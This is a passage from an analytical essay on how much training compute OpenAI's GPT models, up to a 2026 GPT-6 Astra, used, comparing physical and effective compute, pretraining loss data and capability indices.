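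OpenAI could instead have kept the small base model and spent far more on post-training. In the illustration, bringing the total to $200 million would mean spending $180 million on post-training, 90 times as much as before. Epoch AI doubts that OpenAI had enough good tasks to train on, or enough compute for the necessary experiments. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. On this account, OpenAI scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

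The claim about the saving is better supported than the claim about time, which is Epoch AI's inference about decisions inside OpenAI. There is some evidence that post-training was hard to get right. Two people involved in developing o3, the successor to o1, told The Information that the model's gains largely vanished when OpenAI turned it into a chat version.

Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If OpenAI also used GPT-4.5 to help train smaller models, as Lambert suspects, GPT-5's total leaves out that contribution.

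### Limit, pause or serving costs

Others thought OpenAI had turned away from larger models because pretraining no longer worked. Nusca wrote that the approach was nearing its limits. According to The Decoder's summary, changes to pretraining that helped small models did not carry over to larger ones, and OpenAI was running out of high-quality web text. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes a prediction by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist: "Pretraining as we know it will unquestionably end".

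The Llama 3 comparison is evidence against the strong claim that pretraining had reached its limit. If it had, a larger base model would add little even with reasoning training on top, and OpenAI would have no reason to give GPT-6 more pretraining than GPT-4.5. The weaker claim that good text runs short before chips do is consistent with what GPT-4.5's engineers said about data. They did not think the shortage was final. One expected models to learn more from the same text through a series of gains, "10% here, 20% there", and thought it foolish to predict a hard limit.

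Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) that pretraining was not the best use of compute in 2025, because o1 beat GPT-4.5 on most problems. But he added that pretraining was not dead, "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". Returns are log-linear when each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain. Reasoning was still improving faster than that, and once it slowed to the same pace, spending on both would make sense again. Altman had similarly said in late 2024 that OpenAI was putting o1 and its successors first and lacked the compute to launch many things in parallel, The Information reported.

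This view predicts a return to larger runs once post-training becomes expensive. With post-training compute growing about tenfold every four months, a $2 million cost rises to $180 million in about eight months. Epoch AI expected such growth to last little more than a year, and forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You did not expect a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. Such a run would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025, which he called "pretty irresponsible" when the company needed them for users and experiments.

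The cost of serving users could also have decided the matter. When it released GPT-4.5, OpenAI said it might not keep offering such a compute-intensive model to developers. Wildeford estimates that about 98 percent of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users paid nothing, so a fast and cheap model was worth more to the company than a slightly better one. Lambert thought OpenAI had scaled the model beyond what the hardware of the time could serve, and called GPT-4.5 "ahead of its time". He predicted that within about a year most models in use would be both fast and as large as GPT-4.5.

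Epoch AI is unsure how much serving costs mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a small one. If serving costs were the deciding factor, developers can be expected to keep training large models for their own use while selling smaller ones, until better chips make the large ones affordable to serve. Chow and Gross-Whitaker argue that serving costs would eventually favour large models anyway. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each one costs money. A model with three times the active parameters costs about the same per answer if it needs a third as many tokens.

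The pause explains the most with the fewest assumptions, and both the shortage of text and the cost of serving would have strengthened the case for it. But one would expect a small GPT-5 under any of these explanations, so its release could not show which was right. The most direct test would have been to give GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training as the smaller models. Wildeford had hoped that GPT-5 would be GPT-4.5 with that training.

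## GPT-6 Astra and the size of the 2026 training runs

OpenAI went back to larger training runs in 2026. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra after what it called its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI has not disclosed the run's FLOP, so any figure is again an outsider's estimate, but this time the company has given a chip count.

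Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that Astra was the first model the company had pretrained on more than 100,000 GPUs. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, has "DBUs", but this must be a slip, because 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, covers the same briefing and has "GPUs". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the same number in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. When asked whether Astra was a new pretraining run and how big the model was, Brockman said that OpenAI was not discussing such details.

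OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives prices and dozens of test scores but not the number of parameters, tokens, chips or FLOP. No research body appears to have published a compute estimate either. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, written for Epoch AI, analyses only the model's capabilities.

### What 100,000 GPUs can do

The type of chip is also on record. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of the company's Grace Blackwell chips, as The Next Web (2026) reported. A Blackwell GPU has a peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, 30 days of training would come to:

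100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2.59 × 10^6 = 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about 12 times GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25. A 90-day run would come to 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, about 37 times GPT-4. These figures illustrate what the hardware could do. OpenAI has not disclosed the run's length or the utilisation, and nobody outside the company knows whether the run used all the chips throughout.

With 8-bit numbers, the same cluster could do twice as many operations in the same time:

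| Length of run | 16-bit (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 | 8-bit (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10^26 | 12 times | 5.2 × 10^26 | 25 times |
| 60 days | 5.2 × 10^26 | 25 times | 1.0 × 10^27 | 49 times |
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10^26 | 37 times | 1.6 × 10^27 | 74 times |
| 120 days | 1.0 × 10^27 | 49 times | 2.1 × 10^27 | 99 times |

Allowing for utilisation of 30 to 50 percent widens the range to between 1.9 × 10^26 and 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, a factor of 13.

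The estimate could double again, because Huang may have been referring to modules rather than GPUs. Nvidia's GB200, the basic Grace Blackwell module, combines one ordinary processor with two GPUs, so 100,000 modules would contain 200,000 GPUs. Vladimir Nesov counts modules in *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, and estimates that 100,000 of them provide 5 × 10^26 FLOP a month, twice the 16-bit figure for 30 days. However, Clark and Brockman both spoke of GPUs, and they are the better authorities on OpenAI's own run.

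The table also covers only pretraining, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much reinforcement learning Astra received. If OpenAI continued pretraining from an existing base model, the total should include the compute used to train that base model.

Astra's knowledge cutoff suggests roughly how long the run could have lasted. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of April 2026, and OpenAI released the model 126 days after the end of that month. If OpenAI collected all the text before it started pretraining, a 90-day run would have left only five weeks for reinforcement learning and safety testing, which is very little time. Brockman recalls that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, and it came out the following March. On this reasoning, 120 days looks too long for Astra's run, and 60 days fits more comfortably.

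But a developer can add newer text partway through training, so the run could have started well before April. It may also have been interrupted. 吕 links to an August report that OpenAI was holding back frontier training for two weeks, though it is unclear whether that affected Astra or another model.

### Far from the convention's GPT-6

Despite this uncertainty, the run was far smaller than the 2.1 × 10^29 FLOP that the hundredfold convention implies for GPT-6. The 90-day run in 16-bit arithmetic falls short by a factor of 270, and even 120 days in 8-bit falls short by a factor of about 100. At the 16-bit rate, the cluster would have needed 67 years to reach 2.1 × 10^29 FLOP, and the 400,000 GPUs that Huang wrote were coming online next would need about 17 years.

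The convention counts each tenfold increase in training compute as half a version number. On that scale, 30 days of 16-bit training would make Astra a GPT-4.5, and 90 days would make it a GPT-4.8. Only the longest 8-bit run in the table would make it a GPT-5. Astra was also not a hundredfold step up from the actual GPT-5. If GPT-5 took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, the 16-bit runs of 30 and 90 days are 5 and 16 times as large. A hundredfold increase would have taken the cluster 19 months at 16-bit precision.

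Epoch AI's more modest 2025 forecast, that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, did much better. At the 16-bit rate, Astra's run would have passed GPT-4.5's estimated 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP after 24 days. OpenAI's description of the run as its largest also supports the forecast, unless "largest" refers only to the number of chips. The forecast would be wrong only if the run was very short or utilisation was very poor.

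### The models between GPT-5 and GPT-6

OpenAI trained other models between GPT-5 and Astra, and at least some of the growth in compute probably came with them. It trained one of these, GPT-5.5, on GB200 systems at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone*, a second-hand account. If Astra's run was the first on more than 100,000 GPUs, GPT-5.5 used no more than that number. At 40 percent utilisation, 90 days of 16-bit pretraining would then have taken at most 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, though the GPU limit doesn't establish a minimum.

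Most claims about GPT-5.5's base model are rumour. The website Argus Report describes a new base model, code-named Spud, which OpenAI supposedly announced on 16 April 2026 as the foundation for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6. By this account, OpenAI finished pretraining it at Abilene on 24 March, on more than 100,000 H100s. The chip count conflicts with Brockman's statement that Astra was the first model to use so many, and the chip type conflicts with the report of GB200 systems.

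The rumoured date is at least compatible with what Sam Altman told an infrastructure conference on 12 March. He said OpenAI was then training a model in Abilene that he thought would be the best in the world. *GPT-6*, a web page that collects news about the model, says he probably meant GPT-6. But if the rumoured date is right, he could equally have meant the base model for GPT-5.5, which would have been less than two weeks from completion.

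*My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, gives an outside estimate of about 10^27 FLOP for Spud. It starts from a 300-megawatt site, which can run about 200,000 H100s with a combined peak of 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Three months at 40 percent utilisation gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. About 80,000 Blackwell GPUs would have the same 8-bit speed, so the estimate is compatible with Brockman's remark. But it only calculates what a company of OpenAI's size could have done in late 2025, and it includes no evidence about OpenAI's actual training run.

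This figure is also easy to misuse. Comparing it with the 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP for 90 days of Astra makes OpenAI's largest run look smaller than an earlier one. The contradiction disappears when both figures are calculated for 8-bit arithmetic, because Astra's is then 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

Outsiders know even less about GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Astra replaced. Franzen quotes Clark as saying that the jump from Sol to Astra, on the tests OpenAI runs during pretraining, was larger than the jump to Sol from earlier models. If Sol improved on its predecessors in those tests, it presumably had a different base model from theirs, or a further-trained version of the same one. Based on the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, Nesov thinks both companies probably continue pretraining existing base models. Sol could then be GPT-5.5's base model with more training, but this is a guess.

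### Anthropic's correction

Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who now work at Anthropic and have access to its records, corrected estimates of this kind on 4 December 2026. They disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them considerably less. The same day, Kaplan published the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models in reply to a similar release by OpenAI.

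Some models below the line had advanced the frontier. Kaplan's explanation, as 机器之心 summarises it, is that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. He thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it did not limit its pace of research. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it.

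Anthropic had a political reason to pick 10^26 as the dividing line. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use that threshold to decide which models count as frontier models and carry special safety obligations. Anthropic had been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25, and the disclosure supports its case that the existing one is too high. This makes its choice of what to disclose worth noting, but gives little reason to doubt the number.

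The word "most" allows for exceptions, though, because Anthropic's small and medium-sized models count towards the majority along with its large ones. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with more than 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and probably for Claude Opus 5.5. (OpenAI's launch post describes Mythos as Fable with fewer safeguards.) He thought the models below 10^26 FLOP included some earlier Opus models, probably the later ones in the Opus 4 series.

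This forced Nesov to revise his own figures. He had estimated about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for an Opus 4 model and now thinks its developers used a smaller model, less text for each parameter, and 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic. The 6ND rule reproduces both totals:

| Nesov's assumptions for Opus 4 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
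| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The drop is a factor of about four, with the smaller model and the lower ratio of text to parameters each contributing a factor of about two. The new inputs are as much guesses as the old ones, chosen to get the total under 10^26 FLOP while still explaining Anthropic's prices. Nesov similarly cut a forecast for the first frontier models of 2027, from the 6 × 10^27 FLOP in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* to 1.5 × 10^27 for Anthropic's next large model.

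The exchange began when backslashN called the disclosure very bad news for proposed international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large clusters, because dangerous models might not need a large cluster. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5 and guesses that methods developed in 2026 reduce the compute needed threefold. If so, a model as good as Fable 5 would still take 10^26 FLOP, and a model as good as the later Fable 5.2 would take more.

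### How far to trust the figures for OpenAI

Anthropic had corrected an outsider before. In March 2025, Willison (2025) posted a note whose author had heard from the company that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The known errors were therefore all overestimates. One likely reason is that outsiders can see how many chips a company has and tend to assume that it uses as many as possible in one long run. Another is that they infer compute from capability, which overstates compute when algorithms improve quickly.

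This casts the most doubt on the estimate for Spud, which used the same reasoning for Spud and Mythos and put both at about 10^27 FLOP. If Mythos took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the figure Nesov now uses for Fable 5, the estimate was about three times too high for Anthropic's model, and there is no particular reason to think it was more accurate for OpenAI's. The estimate also assumed that 8-bit arithmetic had become standard for large models, which Nesov no longer assumes for Opus 4. That is also a small reason to give more weight to the 16-bit columns for Astra.

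The estimate for Astra is more reliable because OpenAI has disclosed how many chips it used for pretraining, which is much better evidence than how many it owns. Capability would be a poor substitute for that figure. Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, Lee reports, but Astra's run could easily have used several times as much compute as Fable's.

The correction to Opus 4 cannot be applied unchanged to Astra either, because it would give a quarter of 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, or 1.9 × 10^26. That is slightly less than GPT-4.5 is thought to have taken, and Astra's run was OpenAI's largest. If "largest" refers to compute, any estimate for Astra should be at least GPT-4.5's roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's statement that most of its models fall below 10^26 FLOP gives no such minimum for Claude. The most defensible estimate for Astra's pretraining is therefore between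 2 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, or 10 to 74 times GPT-4's compute, with the middle of that range more likely than either end.

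## Measuring a generation by capability instead of compute

GPT-6 Astra used perhaps 10 to 74 times GPT-4's training compute, far less than the 10,000 times expected under the hundredfold convention. But developers also improved their methods in the three and a half years between the two models, so each FLOP produced more capability in 2026 than in 2023. Counting that improvement might make the gap large enough to fit the convention.

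The usual measure is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. "Algorithmic" is used loosely here and normally covers better training data as well as better model designs. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the compute, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calls that a compute-equivalent gain of 2.

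These gains compound. Suppose a developer uses 10 times as much compute as it did three years earlier, and efficiency has grown sixfold each year:

10 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 2,160

The new model should then be about as capable as one trained by the old methods with 2,160 times the old compute. Hardware and longer training account for a factor of 10, and the assumed rate of sixfold a year over three years accounts for a factor of 216. At threefold a year the total would be 270, and at tenfold it would be 10,000.

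### Where the sixfold estimate comes from

Sixfold a year is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They first had to compare models years apart, which no single test allows, because old tests become too easy and new ones are hopeless for old models. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, by fitting one equation to all of them:

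score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The next step relates capability to training compute F:

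C = k ln F + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute raises capability, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Compute has grown while methods have improved, so their effects are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within families of models trained the same way at different sizes. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 to capability. With k fixed, they calculated b for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

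The split between compute and methods looks plausible. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year, and subtracting 0.297 for methods leaves 0.25 for compute. With k at 0.168, that corresponds to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, the same as the long-run growth rate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

The sixfold figure itself is very uncertain, mainly because the three families disagree about k:

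| Model family | k | Yearly efficiency gain | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 times |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 times |

Each family has only four models. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it, and the largest Llama 3.1 model took more compute than any other model in the three families. The full range is therefore 1 to 50 times a year. Over three years that compounds to between 1 and 125,000 times, so the 2,160 in the example could be anywhere from 10 to more than a million. The older *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies a lower rate of about threefold a year, based on a total gain of about 20,000 times over nine years.

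The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's updated version of the capability scale, puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When k is converted to that scale, a hundredfold increase in compute with unchanged methods adds about 18 points, or 13 to 22 depending on the Llama family. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-4.5 at 137.2. That gain of 11 points is only slightly more than the 9 that a tenfold increase in compute alone would add.

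### What OpenAI's loss figures show

Capability scores reflect every stage of training, and often long reasoning before each answer, whereas pretraining loss measures only the first stage. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wrote that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

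OpenAI measured each base model's loss on the same held-out code from its own codebase. It reports the result as log-perplexity, another name for the pretraining loss.

The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Its last column converts each loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain.

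| Base model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 2.4 |
| Lowest losses in 2026 | below 0.8 | below 2.2 |

The roughly tenfold increase in compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 lowered the loss by 0.034, or 3.7 percent. Because the GPT-4 figure is rounded, the drop could be from about 0.029 to 0.039. Under the scaling law fitted before GPT-3, a tenfold increase should lower the loss by 11 percent, but that law was based on ordinary text and set no minimum for the loss. Code is more predictable than ordinary text, and a larger share of its remaining loss may be impossible to remove.

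Later models reduced loss much further than GPT-4.5 did. A loss of 0.8 is 0.11 below GPT-4's, more than three times the reduction GPT-4.5 achieved. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI began getting groundbreaking results in mathematics from a model with a loss of about 0.76, and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

These losses can't yet establish how many hundredfolds of effective compute OpenAI gained, because two ways of converting them give results that differ by a factor of 100. If every tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.034, reaching 0.8 with GPT-4's methods would take about 1,700 times GPT-4's compute, or between 900 and 4,200 times allowing for rounding. But the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08 with an estimated eightfold increase in compute. At that rate, 17 times GPT-4's compute would be enough, and Astra's larger training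 run could account for the whole improvement.

GPT-4o used a new set of tokens, which may also affect the comparison. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that OpenAI did not correct for this. The new set is larger and splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. Without a correction, the losses from GPT-4o onwards would look too high next to GPT-4's, and GPT-4.5 would have improved by more than 0.034.

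The chart also bears on two compute estimates that rested on indirect evidence. Mowshowitz finds little difference on it between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. That supports the view that GPT-5 had a smaller base model than GPT-4.5. He also finds that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. One outside estimate puts the compute for GPT-5.5's base model at 10^27 FLOP, nearly five times GPT-4.5's. If that were right, the extra compute and more than a year of better methods would have barely improved the loss, which is another reason to think the estimate is too high.

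### The bend in early 2026

Two days after OpenAI released the data, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper plots the losses of 13 models against their release dates and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate the loss falls by 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

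The most mundane explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power that it had been unable to exploit. The base model code-named Spud dates from around March 2026, which matches the timing of the break, and Greg Brockman has described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of Astra, would also leave time for a large run of three or four months. gw faults METR for omitting this explanation and thinks any alternative has to improve on it.

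The figures fit gw's account well. The loss fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5, released in November 2022, to below 0.8 four years later, an average of about 0.05 a year. GPT-4 accounted for 0.08 of that drop within months. Apart from GPT-4.5, the loss then stayed flat for a long time, which makes the drop in 2026 look steeper. If OpenAI was catching up, the new rate should not last. If it has found a lasting way to improve faster, perhaps with AI doing part of the research, the loss should keep falling by about 0.15 a year through 2027. Two or three more base models would do much to show which explanation is right.

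The choice of test could also explain part of the bend. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes on AI, has suggested that the bend may be an artefact, because the held-out text is code and developers now train on more code. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve, though he notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, offers some evidence against Ord's concern. He measured the losses of 19 models with public parameters on web text, code and miscellaneous data. Losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and each had much the same relation to capability. However, none of the 19 was an OpenAI model.

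Capability scores show no comparable bend. Lee reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's index, 16 points above GPT-5. The two models came out 13 months apart, so the gain is about 15 points a year, close to the frontier trend of 16.6 points a year that Ivanov quotes from Epoch AI. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers proposed in December 2026 that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a model could predict single tokens much better than its predecessors but gain less from writing out long chains of reasoning. METR presents this only as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

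The most useful missing data are the compute figures. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That chart would show how much of the fall came from larger runs, and therefore how much OpenAI's efficiency had improved.

### What loss leaves out

Pachocki published the losses as part of a proposal for developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that loss is too narrow for this purpose, and his examples are just as relevant to defining a generation by loss.

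Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, according to oaoage's summary of Kaplan's post, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, a capability index that Anthropic uses. OpenAI's models show a larger gap:

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had clearly the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses are practically equal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. AECI's values are close to those of Epoch AI's index, where 18 points correspond to a hundredfold increase in compute. By that conversion, OpenAI gained more than a hundredfold in effective compute from post-training and longer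 reasoning, while the base model hardly improved.

Kaplan also warns that developers can move the loss by changing how they set up training or format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so is its perplexity. An auditor would notice this, but subtler changes might go unnoticed. Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous.

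Even so, Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lower loss can also come with greater capability. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than earlier models and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

To measure improvement that loss does not capture, Ivanov used a linear regression to predict a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and its base model's loss. At a constant loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year at the frontier of open models. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the loss barely changed, while the index score rose from 125.8 to 152.0, or 9.5 points a year.

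Pachocki had acknowledged most of these problems himself. Larsen and colleagues list his four caveats: losses are hard to compare across companies, they don't correspond to tests that people can act on, they leave out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. That minimum matters for judging the size of a step. On OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the loss that can still be removed if the minimum is 0.6, but about a sixth if it is 0.3.

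### GPT-5 and GPT-6 in effective compute

The next table shows effective compute for each step in the GPT series, calculated from a yearly rate of efficiency gains, the central compute estimates and the time between the models' publication dates. For Astra, it uses the midpoint of the plausible range on a log scale, which is 11 times GPT-5's compute.

| Step | Years | Growth in training compute | Effective compute, threefold a year | Effective compute, sixfold a year |
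|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 1.3 | 165 times | 670 times | 1,600 times |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 2.8 | 67 times | 1,400 times | 10,000 times |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 2.4 | 2.4 times | 34 times | 180 times |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 1.1 | 11 times | 37 times | 77 times |

At sixfold a year, GPT-5 was more than a hundredfold step, and Astra was close to one. Astra's compute is uncertain, so its step could be anywhere from 27-fold to 220-fold. The capability index gives similar results. GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4, which is above the 18 points expected from a hundredfold step, and Astra scored 16 points more than GPT-5, which is slightly below. This isn't independent support, because the sixfold rate and the 18 points both depend on the same estimate of k.

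The defence holds only if efficiency has risen quickly. For GPT-5 to count as a hundredfold step, efficiency must have grown at least 4.7-fold a year, which is within the range that Ho and colleagues give but above the older threefold estimate. For Astra, the required growth is nearly eightfold a year if its training run was mid-sized, and about threefold if the run was at the top of the plausible range. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train is some evidence of rapid gains, though it doesn't include a yearly rate.

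A yearly average may not hold for a particular model, and it clearly fails for GPT-4.5. Nearly two years of sixfold yearly gains, on top of ten times the compute, would make GPT-4.5 a step of more than 300 times over GPT-4. Its capability score corresponds to a step of about 17 times, which fits the name GPT-4.5 better. OpenAI probably trained it with methods from 2023 or early 2024, and it did not have the reasoning training that brought much of the later gain.

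GPT-5's score has the opposite problem because it comes from a high reasoning setting, at which the model writes at length before answering. Some of the measured gain therefore comes from computation done when someone uses the model, which does not count as either actual or effective training compute.

Scale is a harder problem, because comparing old and new methods on large models is too expensive, and the gains on small ones may be different. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. (This is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not the analyst behind the GPT-4 leak.) With 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, and better models 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44 times, or less than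 twofold a year. That is far below sixfold, though it excludes post-training and whatever companies keep secret.

GPT-5 took about 5 million times as much compute as those experiments, and Patel and Han think the data gains may be smaller at that scale. The choice of training text matters a great deal for a small model because it has little capacity, whereas a large model can still learn the useful parts of mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which gives worse results than using a larger, less strictly filtered collection.

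Model improvements may save more compute at large scale than they do in small experiments. Many of them stop long runs from failing or let a developer spread the work over more chips. Such a method saves almost nothing on a small model, but a run on 100,000 GPUs might not work without it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind all GPT models, with the LSTM, the older design it largely replaced. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a fairly high loss, which takes little compute to reach, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss. Other changes, including later refinements of the transformer, made about the same difference at every scale tested. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test whether efficiency gains depend on scale, so they assume that they don't.

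Even if the sixfold rate is right, the defence depends on switching from physical to effective compute after GPT-4. The convention came from physical compute, which grew about 100 times per generation up to GPT-4, with further gains from better methods. In effective compute, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 1,400 times at the threefold rate and 10,000 times at the sixfold rate. The two steps from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra together come to about 1,200 times at the threefold rate and 14,000 times at the sixfold rate. At either rate, they add up to about the same increase as the single step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so Astra would be GPT-5 if generations were measured by effective compute throughout.

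## Why the first hundredfold took fifteen months and later ones take years

The plain FLOP used in OpenAI's largest training runs has grown more slowly with every step since GPT-3. The table uses the central compute estimates and the dates OpenAI made each model public. It omits GPT-5, which took less compute than GPT-4.5.

| Step | Dates | Months | Growth in training compute | Growth per year | Time for a hundredfold at that pace |
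|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | February 2019 to May 2020 | 15 | 165 times | 53 times | 14 months |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | May 2020 to March 2023 | 34 | 67 times | 4.5 times | 3.1 years |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | March 2023 to February 2025 | 23 | 10 times | 3.2 times | 3.9 years |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-6 Astra | February 2025 to September 2026 | 18 | 2.7 times | 1.9 times | 7 years |

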